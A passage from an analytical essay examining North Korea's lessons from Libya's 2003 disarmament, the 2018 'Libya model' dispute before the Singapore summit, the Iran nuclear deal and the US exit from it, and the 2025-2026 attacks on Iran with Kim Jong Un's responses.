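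North Korea's conclusion does not depend on a plot, however, because Libya gave up a means of defence and its new partners later found an unrelated reason to attack. The spokesman also credited songun, and the military capacity built under it, with deterring war, which is a broader remedy than nuclear weapons alone.

The claim that disarming states "took the economic bait" and suffered for it comes from 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), in which an outside analyst described how he thought North Korea's leaders saw Libya and two other countries. Writers sometimes wrongly attribute it to Pyongyang, as the Daily NK column does. The analyst's article appeared a few hours before reports of the Foreign Ministry's statement. He predicted that anyone in the North Korean elite who still favoured a nuclear deal would now keep quiet, which is plausible, but nobody outside that elite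 can check it.

North Korea's Foreign Ministry had just said that American promises were worthless, and the State Department's response did little to counter that. Its spokesman Mark Toner said that the air raids had nothing to do with Libya's nuclear dismantlement and that Qaddafi had brought them on himself by attacking civilians. Asked whether the United States might attack North Korea after it disarmed, he said "I'm not going to go there", according to a news report republished by No Base Stories Korea (2011). He gave no security assurance, though a spokesman could hardly invent one at a press briefing.

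On 21 February 2013, nine days after North Korea's third nuclear test, KCNA said that the "tragic consequences" in countries which "abandoned halfway their nuclear programs" proved that North Korea had been far-sighted in choosing the nuclear option. KCNA named no country, but *North Korea Cites 'Tragedy' of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs* (Chance, 2013) took this as an apparent reference to Libya. KCNA's lesson was about nuclear weapons, whereas the lesson the Foreign Ministry drew in 2011 was about military strength in general.

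KCNA named Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi in a commentary two days after the fourth nuclear test of 6 January 2016. It argued that both had met destruction after losing the foundations of their nuclear programmes and giving them up. Iraq fits this argument badly, because UN inspectors dismantled its programme after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam never traded it for an American promise, so his fall is evidence that states without a bomb can be invaded, but not of whether the United States keeps its bargains.

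By then some senior Americans were publicly drawing much the same lesson. Dan Coats, Trump's first director of national intelligence, said in 2017 that the lesson of Libya was, unfortunately, "If you had nukes, never give them up."

### The dispute of spring 2018

In March 2018 Trump agreed to meet Kim. Bolton, soon to become national security adviser, said in a radio interview that the only thing to discuss with North Korea was which ports and air bases American ships and planes should use to carry its nuclear programme to Oak Ridge, where Libya's had gone. Wuite, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes the interview. On 27 April Kim met the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, and they declared a shared goal of a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons.

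Two days later, on 29 April, Bolton gave two television interviews. On CBS, Margaret Brennan asked whether Kim would have to agree to give up his weapons before the United States made any concession. Bolton agreed and said, "I think we're looking at the Libya model of 2003-2004", according to CBS News' *Full transcript* (2018). He added that North Korea's steps could differ from Libya's so long as they were "concrete and tangible". When Brennan asked about reports that Kim would disarm in return for an American promise not to invade, Bolton said he had heard this before and called the North Korean "propaganda playbook" "an infinitely rich resource".

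On Fox News, Bolton acknowledged that Libya's programme had been much smaller than North Korea's, as AFP's *Libya denuclearization model for N.Korea* (2018) reports. He also wanted North Korea to disclose everything and let American inspectors help verify it, "following Libya", according to Talking Points Memo's *Raising Eyebrows, Bolton Says US Has ‘Libya Model’ In Mind*. On 8 May, Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal.

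North Korea protested publicly on 16 May. The Korea Policy Institute's *Imperiled DPRK-US Summit* (2018) recounts that it cancelled high-level talks with South Korea because of Max Thunder, a joint US-South Korean air exercise. Kim Kye Gwan, the first vice foreign minister and a veteran of earlier nuclear talks, issued a statement the same day, which the BBC's *North Korea* reproduces in full. He attacked the formula of "abandoning nuclear weapons first, compensating afterwards" and called it a sinister attempt to impose on his country "the destiny of Libya or Iraq". He expressed "repugnance" towards Bolton by name. He said North Korea would have to reconsider the summit if the United States tried to force "unilateral nuclear abandonment", but that a sincere American approach would get the response it deserved.

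The White House press secretary, Sarah Sanders, played down Bolton's remarks. She said there was no "cookie cutter model" and that this was "the President Trump model", according to CNN's *Pence* (2018).

Trump went further on 17 May, when he met NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg. He said he was not considering the Libyan model at all and that Kim would stay in power, "running his country". Kim would also get "protections that will be very strong" (Los Angeles Times, *Trump promises North Korea ‘protections’ in a nuclear deal*, 2018). Trump said of Libya, "We decimated that country", and pointed out that Washington had never told Qaddafi it would protect him. He then warned that "that model would take place if we don't make a deal" (Diamond, *President Trump dismisses "Libyan model" on North Korea*, 2018).

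Trump was broadly right that Qaddafi had no American guarantee, and his offer to Kim went beyond anything Bush had promised Libya. But he didn't say what protections Kim would get. That same afternoon he called the Iran nuclear deal "ridiculous" and promised that the new sanctions on Iran would be "massive", according to a White House transcript published by NATO.

Over the next three days Trump began to have doubts about the summit. The New York Times reported that he feared it could become a "political embarrassment" and was asking aides whether to go ahead, according to Fortune (2018). On 21 May Vice President Mike Pence told Fox News that "this will only end like the Libya model ended" if Kim didn't make a deal. When the interviewer, Martha MacCallum, said that some people had seen that as a threat, Pence replied, "Well, I think it's more of a fact," according to Democracy Now! Moon met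 Trump at the White House the next day to try to keep the summit on course.

Choe Son Hui, a vice foreign minister who dealt with the United States, answered Pence on 24 May. Her statement appears in English and Korean in the Korea Policy Institute's *North Korea Rejects the Libya Model; U.S Cancels the June 12 Summit* (2018). She called Pence a "political dummy" for comparing a nuclear-armed state with Libya, which had "simply installed a few items of equipment and fiddled around with them". She said North Korea had sacrificed much to build up its strength "in order not to follow in Libya's footstep". She told Washington it could choose between a meeting room and a "nuclear-to-nuclear showdown", and said she would suggest that Kim reconsider the summit if it did not change course.

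Trump cancelled the summit within hours. In an interview broadcast that day, he had said there was "a good chance" of the meeting, according to WDEF's *Trump says “there’s a good chance” North Korea summit will happen*. In his letter to Kim, he blamed the "tremendous anger and open hostility" of the latest North Korean statement and described American nuclear weapons as "so massive and powerful" that he prayed they would never have to be used. North Korea had blown up tunnels at Punggye-ri, its nuclear test site, earlier that day. It had invited foreign journalists to watch, but no inspectors from the test ban organisation, who could have judged how much damage the explosions did.

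Davenport and Atlas (2018), in *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning*, thought Trump wanted to look strong by cancelling the summit himself rather than risk North Korea doing so. If so, the tactic worked. On 25 May Kim Kye Gwan said North Korea was ready to talk "at any time" and that its earlier comments had been "just a reaction to the unbridled remarks made by the U.S. side". Less than 24 hours after the cancellation, Trump said the two governments were talking again. On 26 May Kim Jong Un held an emergency meeting with Moon and expressed his "fixed will" to meet Trump.

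The summit took place in Singapore on 12 June, as originally scheduled. In their joint statement, Trump committed to providing security guarantees and Kim committed to the complete denuclearization of the Korean peninsula, with no timetable for either.

### Two meanings of "Libya model"

Bolton was talking about the disarmament procedure of 2003 and 2004, while Trump and Pence meant Qaddafi's overthrow seven years later. Diamond noticed the difference on the day Trump spoke, and Davenport and Atlas concluded that Trump had not understood what Bolton meant.

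The phrase "Libya model" was already ambiguous by March 2011. That month Scott Snyder, a Korea specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *The "Libya Model" and What's Next in North Korea* that Washington had held Libya up to the North Koreans as a route to normal diplomatic relations. He thought they might now draw a very different lesson from Libya, which was to keep their nuclear weapons at all costs.

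The two North Korean diplomats seem to have distinguished the meanings of "Libya model" more clearly than the Americans did. In the Korean text of the 16 May statement, Kim Kye Gwan objects to a *bangsik*, a method or formula, for giving up nuclear weapons, and argues that this method leads to Libya's fate. Choe was answering Pence, who had threatened North Korea with an overthrow like Libya's. She uses an idiom about following in the wheel tracks of the cart ahead, which means repeating someone else's failure.

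Pence's version also made little sense as a threat. He warned that Kim would end up like Qaddafi if he refused a deal, but Qaddafi had accepted one. North Korean officials could reasonably conclude that the United States might overthrow Kim whether or not he disarmed, which made Libya an especially poor example given the assurance dilemma.

On 17 May, Trump said Kim could suffer Libya's fate if there was no deal, and Pence repeated the threat four days later. Democracy Now! quotes Trump as calling that fate "total decimation". Davenport and Atlas point out that North Korea did not respond publicly to Trump and criticized Pence and Bolton instead. The anger may have been real, but Pyongyang directed it at officials whom Trump could overrule, and kept open the possibility of the meeting it wanted with him.

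The Libya model suited North Korea badly even as a procedure for disarmament. In 2018, Davenport and Atlas estimated that North Korea had 10 to 20 warheads and the plants to make material for more. Inspectors had missed some material even in Libya, where there was far less to find. Wuite argued that North Korea would have to disarm in phases, probably starting with a halt to tests, then a freeze on making nuclear material and finally cuts in warheads. He also pointed out that Washington had rewarded Libya in stages as it made progress, so Libya is a weaker precedent for withholding all rewards until the end than Bolton's answer on CBS suggested.

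### What North Korea was objecting to

In 2018, North Korea's diplomats objected partly to the order of events. Kim Kye Gwan rejected disarming first and receiving compensation later, much as the Foreign Ministry had in 2004 when it rejected laying down arms first. The worry is reasonable, because sending the warheads abroad would give Washington its main concession before Kim Jong Un had received his.

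Kim Kye Gwan also called it "absolutely absurd" to compare a nuclear weapon state with Libya, which had been "at the initial stage of nuclear development". Choe's statement mostly reconciles this with his own warning, which seems to depend on the two countries being comparable. In her account, North Korea is unlike Libya because it built an arsenal, so giving the arsenal up would make it more like Libya.

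However, having an arsenal makes a gradual bargain easier. Libya had such limited nuclear equipment that it had little to trade in stages. North Korea could close a test site, then a reactor, then an enrichment plant, and see what it got for each before giving up any warheads. On 25 May Kim Kye Gwan proposed something similar, saying that the first meeting would not solve everything but that "solving even one at a time in a phased way" would improve relations.

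North Korea's stated demands had changed since 2004, when the spokesman asked for energy aid, an end to sanctions and removal from the terrorism list. In 2018 Kim Kye Gwan rejected economic compensation, saying that North Korea had "never had any expectation of US support" in building its economy and would never make such a deal. That claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier request for energy aid, and may have been meant to deny that sanctions had forced Kim Jong Un to negotiate. Kim Kye Gwan's stated precondition for denuclearization was that the United States end its "hostile policy" and its "nuclear threats and blackmail".

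In these statements, North Korea did not say that it would never disarm. A state that has ruled out disarmament has no reason to argue about the order of steps or what it would get in return, except to gain time or shift the blame. The statements of 2011, 2013 and 2016 come much closer to ruling out disarmament. The Foreign Ministry said in 2011 that a country can preserve peace only through its own strength. If that is so, no American promise can replace that strength, whether the promise comes before disarmament or after.

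The statements differ partly because they were made in different circumstances. In 2013 and 2016 KCNA was justifying nuclear tests that had just brought international condemnation. In 2018 the diplomats were preparing for a summit that Kim wanted, and had good reason to sound open to a deal. Neither set of statements reliably shows what Kim privately intended.

The precondition could also be a disguised refusal. Kim Kye Gwan did not define "hostile policy", so Pyongyang could always say that the policy continued. Davenport and Atlas note that North Korea understood denuclearization as a two-sided process that also covered the American nuclear weapons protecting South Korea and Japan. No American president was likely to give up that protection first. The phased approach was easier to test, because each government could take a small step and see the other's response before risking a larger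 one.

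## The Iran nuclear deal and the American exit in 2018

Iran and six world powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) had already tried a phased bargain of this kind. Under an interim agreement that took effect in January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and diluted or converted the 20 per cent material it already had. In return, it could bring home $700 million a month from its oil sales. This gave negotiators time to work out the full nuclear deal, which they concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015.

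### What Iran gave up and what it kept

Before the deal, Iran had installed about 16,400 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*. It had some 2,700 more at Fordow, a smaller underground plant, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Senator Manchin's office put Iran's pre-deal stock of enriched uranium at about 10,000 kilograms.

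The deal itself, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), sets out the main limits. E3/EU+3 was the diplomats' name for the six powers and the European Union. The findings come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018), which inspectors completed two weeks after the American exit.

| | Limit | Duration | Finding in May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
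| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years | No higher than 3.67 per cent |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, containing 202.8 kg of uranium | 15 years | 123.9 kg of uranium |
| Centrifuges at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years | No more than 5,060 |
| Centrifuges at Fordow | 1,044, none enriching uranium | 15 years | No more than 1,044, and no nuclear material |
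| Heavy water, used in reactors suited to making plutonium | 130 tonnes | 15 years | 120.3 tonnes |

Iran's permitted stock of 202.8 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 3.67 per cent, would contain about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235. That is less than a third of the IAEA's 25-kilogram measure for one bomb, so Iran would have had to enrich much more uranium to make a weapon, with less than a third of its former centrifuges. In February 2016 James Clapper, the American director of national intelligence, testified that Iran now needed a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two to three months.

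Iran also gave up its most likely source of plutonium. It had been building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced enough for one or two weapons a year. Iran disabled the core and agreed to rebuild the reactor to a design that would not make weapons-grade plutonium. It promised to send the reactor's spent fuel abroad and not to reprocess any spent fuel for 15 years. It also accepted a ban, with no end date, on work that could help design a nuclear explosive.

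Inspectors could visit the Natanz plant every day. They would also monitor Iran's uranium mills for 25 years and its stock of centrifuge rotors for 20. This made it harder for Iran to run a hidden enrichment plant, because it would have had to obtain the uranium and rotors secretly too. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, Iran could dispute access for up to 24 days.

Iran had to make most of its nuclear cuts before it got the main relief from sanctions. By 16 January 2016, when the IAEA certified the results, Iran had removed about 13,000 centrifuges and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, got rid of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium.

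Libya's centrifuges had gone to Tennessee, but the ones Iran removed under the deal were stored inside Iran, under IAEA monitoring. Iran also kept 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, a research programme on more advanced models and all the engineers who had built its machines. It therefore gave up enriched uranium but kept most of its ability to make more.

### How the six powers paid

The UN ended its nuclear sanctions on the day the IAEA certified that Iran had done the required work. The European Union lifted its ban on importing Iranian oil and let Iranian banks back into SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The United States suspended its secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Iran, and allowed the sale of passenger aircraft.

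Much of the American sanctions relief depended on waivers. The president suspended four sanctions laws for 120 or 180 days at a time and had to keep renewing the waivers. Washington did not have to ask Congress to end the sanctions for good until October 2023, unless the IAEA first concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. So Iran shipped out its uranium at the start, while any American president could end much of the sanctions relief by not renewing the waivers.

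The parties to the deal reaffirmed their commitment to the principles of the UN Charter, but they gave Iran no security assurance, such as a promise not to attack it. The Obama administration said that all its options for preventing an Iranian bomb remained available indefinitely.

Iran also had weaker means of enforcement than the other side. Any of the powers could complain that Iran was not complying and, after a process of about a month, take the complaint to the Security Council. The Council would then have 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it. This procedure, known as snapback, restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. Iran could complain too, but snapback would only restore sanctions on Iran itself, so its real remedy was to stop complying. The deal's text included Iran's warning that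 it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds for doing so.

### Why a later president could leave

Nobody signed the Iran nuclear deal, and its text describes the parties' commitments as "voluntary measures". The Obama administration treated it as a political commitment with no legal force, and said so in a November 2015 letter to Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, who had become secretary of state by the time Trump withdrew the United States from the deal.

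*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that Obama's choices helped cause the American withdrawal. He did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty or arrange for Congress to approve it afterwards, and he even omitted the usual signature for an agreement made on a president's own authority. But a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which Obama had no prospect of getting. The House of Representatives rejected a bill to approve the deal by 269 votes to 162. The deal survived because its opponents could not force a vote on disapproval in the Senate.

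A treaty would not have fully constrained Trump either. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although the Senate had approved it 30 years earlier. Repealing the sanctions laws would probably have protected Iran better than a signed agreement, because Trump could not then have restored those sanctions by letting waivers lapse. He could still have imposed others by executive order.

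European officials thought the deal was binding because the Security Council had endorsed it in Resolution 2231. Stephen Mulligan, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, examined this claim in *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) and found no clear answer. The resolution "calls upon" states to support the deal, which some lawyers read as an appeal and others as an order. In one case, the International Court of Justice treated similar wording as binding because of its context.

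The American promise was fairly clear, whatever its legal force. The administration would make "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal and would not reimpose the sanctions it had lifted, except through the deal's dispute procedure. Trump did not use that procedure, which would have required him to complain that Iran was breaking the deal. The IAEA's reports contained little evidence to support such a complaint.

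### What inspectors had found by 8 May 2018

Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, told its board on 5 March 2018 that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. According to the IAEA, inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in the country and had put about 2,000 seals on material and equipment. They had visited every site they needed to. On 9 May, the day after Trump announced the American exit, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement* (Amano, 2018) again confirmed that Iran was keeping its commitments.

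Iran slightly exceeded the deal's limit on heavy water in February and November 2016, and both times it exported the excess. In its May 2018 report, the IAEA asked for more "timely and proactive cooperation" over visits to some sites. It was also still evaluating whether Iran had any undeclared nuclear material, so it could vouch for the facilities it was monitoring but not yet for the whole country.

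Trump's officials did not dispute that Iran was complying with the deal. On 12 April 2018, less than a month before Trump withdrew from the deal, Pompeo told senators that he had seen no evidence of Iranian non-compliance.

### The case for leaving

Trump's best argument against the deal was that its limits would expire. In Trump (2018), *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, he said that Iran could be on the verge of a bomb "even if Iran fully complies". Iran could start making advanced centrifuges, without their rotors, after eight years. The cap on its installed machines would end after ten years, and the caps on enrichment and stocks after fifteen. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that the machines built in the meantime would give Iran a "surge capacity". By the early 2030s, Iran could have had a large, efficient enrichment industry with the Security Council's approval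 and no nuclear sanctions. On this view, Iran got permanent benefits for pausing its program temporarily, and it was better for the United States to leave while Iran was still a year from a bomb.

He also cited documents that Israel had taken from Iran and published the week before. They concerned weapons work that the IAEA had already reported in 2015, and did not show a breach of the deal. But Iran had told the agency in January 2016 that it had never worked on nuclear weapons. If a government lies about its past bomb programme and keeps the records, it is reasonable to suspect that it wants to resume the work one day, perhaps when the deal's limits run out.

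Trump also complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, that the deal did not cover ballistic missiles and that Iran had spent the money from sanctions relief on missiles and armed groups abroad. In January 2018 he had given Britain, France and Germany a last chance to help fix these faults. Katzman, Kerr and Heitshusen (2018) reported in *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* that a State Department official later said the talks had come close to a supplementary agreement.

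The worry about expiry dates was serious, but leaving in 2018 did not solve it. The caps on enrichment and stockpiles had well over a decade left to run, and Trump gave Iran immediate grounds to ignore them. He hoped renewed sanctions would force Iran to accept a stricter deal. Katzman and his colleagues listed that as a possible outcome but noted that many experts expected otherwise. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to break them. It had not accepted a stricter deal by June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked.

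### North Korea's reading

North Korea had dismissed the deal a week after it was reached, when it still looked like a success. On 21 July 2015 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said his country was "not interested at all" in talks about freezing or dismantling its weapons "unilaterally first", the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *North Korea doesn’t want nuclear deal like Iran’s* reported. This was Pyongyang's first official response to the deal, according to China Daily's *DPRK* (2015). The spokesman said it was "illogical" to compare Iran with North Korea, which already had nuclear weapons and faced constant hostile acts and the "biggest nuclear threat" from the United States. He also said the North's deterrent was not a plaything to put on the negotiating table, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2015).

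On 4 May 2018, four days before the United States left the deal, the newspaper of North Korea's ruling party, *Rodong Sinmun*, accused Washington of trying to isolate Iran through pressure. *North Korea slams U.S. on Iran nuclear deal* (Shim, 2018) quotes the newspaper's complaint that the United States was calling the agreement "terrible" and using "forceful measures" to get into Iranian military bases.

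Pyongyang seems to have made no official comment on the exit that month. Eight days after it, Kim Kye Gwan attacked American demands and cited Libya and Iraq as warnings, but not Iran. He may have thought Iran irrelevant to a state with a finished arsenal. He may also have avoided the subject because leaving the deal was Trump's personal decision, and North Korea was then directing its anger at Bolton and Pence.

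North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, arrived in Tehran on 7 August 2018, the day the United States reimposed its first sanctions on Iran. According to the Iranian account of his meeting with President Hassan Rouhani, published by Iran Watch as *President Rouhani Meets with North Korean Foreign Minister* (2018), Ri called the American withdrawal a violation of international rules, and Rouhani told him that the United States was "untrustworthy and unreliable".

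Ri made his best-known remark on 9 August to Ali Larijani, the speaker of Iran's parliament. He reportedly said that North Korea had agreed to disarm but "we preserve our nuclear science" because the Americans would not abandon their hostility. Mehr, a conservative Iranian news agency, reported the remark, and AFP's *North Korea will preserve know-how despite denuclearisation* (2018) and the South Korean press repeated Mehr's account. Iran had an obvious interest in showing that another government had learned to distrust Trump, and Ri's words had been translated at least once.

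Even if Mehr quoted him correctly, his meaning is still uncertain. A promise to keep "nuclear science" might mean very little, since knowledge outlasts any disarmament deal. It might also cover laboratories, research reactors or even enrichment, which would have directly rejected American terms. Bolton had said on the day of the exit that a deal with North Korea must end all enrichment and reprocessing.

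Analysts in Seoul disagreed about the purpose of the trip. Some diplomatic sources saw it as routine contact with an old friend, according to Yi's *'NK will not give up nuclear science'*. Koh Yu-hwan of Dongguk University thought Ri might want to study how the deal had come about, why Washington had left it and how Iran had responded.

### Did the exit damage the talks with Kim?

Many American experts expected the US exit from the Iran deal to hurt the chances of an agreement with North Korea. Antony Blinken, who had been Obama's deputy secretary of state, asked why Kim would believe Trump's commitments when Trump had torn up an agreement "with which the other party is complying". Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, said that deals can expire but nuclear weapons "can offer lifetime insurance". AFP's *Iran pullout a blow to N. Korea hopes* (2018) quotes both.

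Trump saw no conflict between leaving the Iran deal and negotiating with North Korea. In the speech announcing the exit, he said, "When I make promises, I keep them," and added that Pompeo was at that moment on his way to North Korea. A reporter asked what message the decision sent to Pyongyang, but the official transcript contains no answer.

The next five weeks gave little support to the pessimists. North Korea freed three American prisoners on 9 May, while Pompeo was in Pyongyang. It went on dismantling its nuclear test site, work that satellite images had shown to be well under way on 7 May, and blew up the tunnels on 24 May. The summit did nearly collapse, but over Libya and a military exercise. Kim met Trump in Singapore on 12 June. After the meeting, an Iranian government spokesman warned North Korea that Trump "backtracks from his signature as he travels on a plane", according to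 The Washington Times (2018). (Trump had withdrawn his support for a statement by the G7 group of rich democracies shortly after leaving its summit in Quebec.)

One explanation is that North Korea had little trust in Washington to lose. Jenny Town, then managing editor of the website 38 North, thought the exit damaged American credibility in general. But she said the North already knew that such agreements tend to collapse when governments change, according to The World's *What Trump's Iran decision means for North Korean nuclear talks* (2018). John Delury of Yonsei University told AFP that the North Koreans would worry less about Trump leaving his own deal than about his successor leaving it, as Trump had left Obama's.

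However, the summit is a poor test of how much Kim trusted Trump. Meeting an American president gave Kim prestige without requiring him to give up any warheads, so he had reason to attend even if he expected Trump to break his promises. Any loss of trust would have shown up later, when Kim had to decide how much to give up and what to demand first.

Iran's ambassador in Seoul, Hassan Taherian, claimed that Kim had promised only gradual disarmament at Singapore because he had noted what the United States did to Iran, Libya and Iraq, according to the Asia Society's *The Fate of Iran's Nuclear Deal*. But North Korea had been asking for a step-by-step bargain since at least 2004, so the events of May 2018 cannot have created that demand, though they may have hardened it. The Hanoi summit of February 2019 failed because the two sides disagreed over how much sanctions relief to exchange for how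 much dismantling, and that could easily have happened without any Iranian precedent.

The exit probably did more harm to what Washington could offer. C. Harrison Kim, a historian at the University of Hawaii, asked what kind of denuclearization Trump could accept if he could not live with the Iran deal. Trump had called a deal that let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges under daily inspections a disaster, so he would have found it awkward to accept a partial deal that left North Korea with dozens of warheads for several years. But a partial deal was the only kind Kim Jong Un had shown any sign of accepting.

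### How Iran differs from Libya

The United States gave Libya most of the economic and diplomatic rewards it had offered, and seven years later helped to overthrow Qaddafi for other reasons. It withdrew Iran's sanctions relief after little more than two years, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran's case is therefore better evidence that an American president may abandon a disarmament deal that is working as written. It is weaker evidence that disarming invites attack, since nobody had promised Iran safety and the attack of 2025 came after it had rebuilt its stock of enriched uranium.

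The other five powers stayed in the deal but could not preserve its economic benefits for Iran. The European Union could use a 1996 law to forbid European companies to obey American secondary sanctions, but a company that had to choose between Iran and the United States would nearly always choose the United States. The American exit doomed billions of dollars of business, including sales of Boeing aircraft, according to The Times of Israel. Koh had told AFP that North Korea wanted a "global commitment" to stop Washington from rolling back an agreement on its own, but Washington rolled back the Iran deal even though six powers and a Security Council resolution were behind it.

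Unlike Qaddafi, Iran's leaders could respond by taking their centrifuges out of storage. This gave them some leverage, but it worked slowly and carried a serious risk. American sanctions were due to return in full within 180 days, whereas Iran needed years to build up the stock of enriched uranium it held in 2025. Katzman and his colleagues warned the day after the exit that restarting the programme could prompt Israel or the United States to bomb it.

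Iran's ability to restart was also one of Trump's main objections to the deal. The stored centrifuges and the expiry dates protected Iran if Washington broke its word, but they also made him think Iran would end up with a bomb. This conflict would be worse in a Korean deal, because North Korea has already built and tested the weapons that Iran was only suspected of wanting.

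## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 and North Korea's response

In July 2019, a little over a year after the American exit, Iran exceeded the deal's limits on the amount of its enriched uranium and the level of enrichment. It returned to 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021. That April it began enriching to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. Talks with the Biden administration about restoring the deal broke down in 2022.

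Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, writes in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) that by October 2023 Iran could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. He calls Iran's strategy hedging. Iran worked towards being able to build a bomb quickly but put off the decision to build one.

Iran had two other deterrents, its missiles and the armed groups it supported abroad. Israel weakened both after Hamas, one of those groups, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In September 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon. On 26 October Israeli aircraft destroyed Iran's best air defences and 12 of the mixers Iran used to make solid missile fuel. An American official said Iran was now "essentially naked".

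Iranian scientists were meanwhile moving closer to a weapon. Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected computer modelling, metallurgy and work with explosives that could help build one. By July, American agencies had dropped their judgement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. But neither American nor Israeli intelligence believed that Khamenei had ordered scientists to build a bomb.

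### Two attacks during negotiations

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and opened new nuclear talks with Iran in April. The two sides planned to meet again on 15 June, but on 13 June Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists and many of the country's top commanders. On 19 June Trump gave Iran two weeks to negotiate. Three days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and targeted tunnels at Isfahan.

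Brewer judges that the strikes set the programme back significantly but left the uranium enriched to 60 per cent in tunnels too deep for American bombs. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, so inspectors could no longer check where the uranium was.

Britain, France and Germany began the snapback procedure at the end of August 2025, and UN sanctions returned a month later. Iran had breached the nuclear agreement, but Washington had been the first to leave it. After the agreement collapsed, Iran faced both American and UN sanctions.

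The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing Khamenei. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, points out that nuclear talks were still under way. According to NDTV's *Why US Strikes on Iran Will Harden North Korea's Nuclear Resolve*, Trump said that Iran had been close to a nuclear weapon, which Iran denied. Brewer writes that the attackers had the broader aims of toppling Iran's government and destroying its conventional forces, and that they acted because Iran was weak, protests had spread across the country and its military seemed to be recovering.

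Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases, and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions. They missed the 17 August deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026).

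Iran and the United States still had no agreement in early December. In November the talks stalled over Iran's enriched uranium, and mediators warned that fighting could resume, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council insisted that the uranium would not leave Iran under any deal (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 7 December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not authorised nuclear talks with Washington. He added that no IAEA inspectors were in Iran and that the country was not considering letting them into the bombed sites.

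Iran shipped enriched uranium abroad under the 2015 deal. It may be refusing to do so now because it expects less in return, or because the uranium is the main nuclear leverage it has left.

Neither attack broke a promise of safety, and Iran had not disarmed. However, the American exit from the deal helped create the conditions for Israel's attack, because the caps on enrichment and uranium stocks would otherwise have remained in force. Israel might have gone to war anyway after October 2023, but with the caps in place it would have been much harder to argue that Iran was close to a bomb.

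The timing of the attacks on Iran also suggests that talks offer no protection to a disarming state, which may have to negotiate for months before it receives any security assurance. Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also both spoke of regime change in 2025, so Iran's leaders could doubt that giving up enrichment would end the danger.

### Kim's speeches of September 2025 and March 2026

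Kim spoke to parliament on 21 September 2025, three months after the June strikes. His remark about how the United States treats countries that disarm does not describe Iran well, because Iran was increasing its uranium stockpile when Israel attacked.

Kim also rejected "phased denuclearization", saying that it would destroy the basis for any negotiation. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung had just proposed a phased plan to freeze, then reduce and finally dismantle the North's arsenal. Kim's own diplomats had asked for a phased approach in 2018. Kim said he would never bargain with the enemy to escape sanctions and that "time is on our side". By 2025 he had a larger arsenal and stronger support from Russia and China than in 2018, as Kuhn noted, so he had less need of a deal regardless of what had happened to Iran.

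In the same speech, he said he had no reason not to meet if Washington dropped its "absurd pursuit of other's denuclearization" and wanted peaceful coexistence, and that he still had good memories of Trump. But according to *North Korea Rejects Talks With South Korea, Seeks Them With U.S.* (Davenport, 2025), the Trump administration had suggested that any talks should build on the 2018 Singapore declaration, which calls for complete denuclearization.

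On 23 March 2026, in the fourth week of the war on Iran, Kim told a new parliament that disarmament could not be exchanged for economic benefits or security guarantees. He said that a world in which force tramples on sovereign states "clearly teaches what the true guarantee of a state's existence and peace is" (Aaj News (2026), in *Kim Jong Un says North Korea’s nuclear status is irreversible, threatens South*). Kim did not mention Iran in the speech, but South Korean analysts thought he was referring to it. One of them, Yang Moo-jin of the University of North Korean Studies, said the war had reinforced Pyongyang's "long-standing argument" for nuclear weapons (Kapoor (2026), in *North Korea's Kim Jong Un doubles down on nuclear program*).

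This refusal was much clearer than North Korea's statements in 2018, when it was still arguing about the order of steps. A security assurance cannot solve the problem if Kim won't accept one on any terms.

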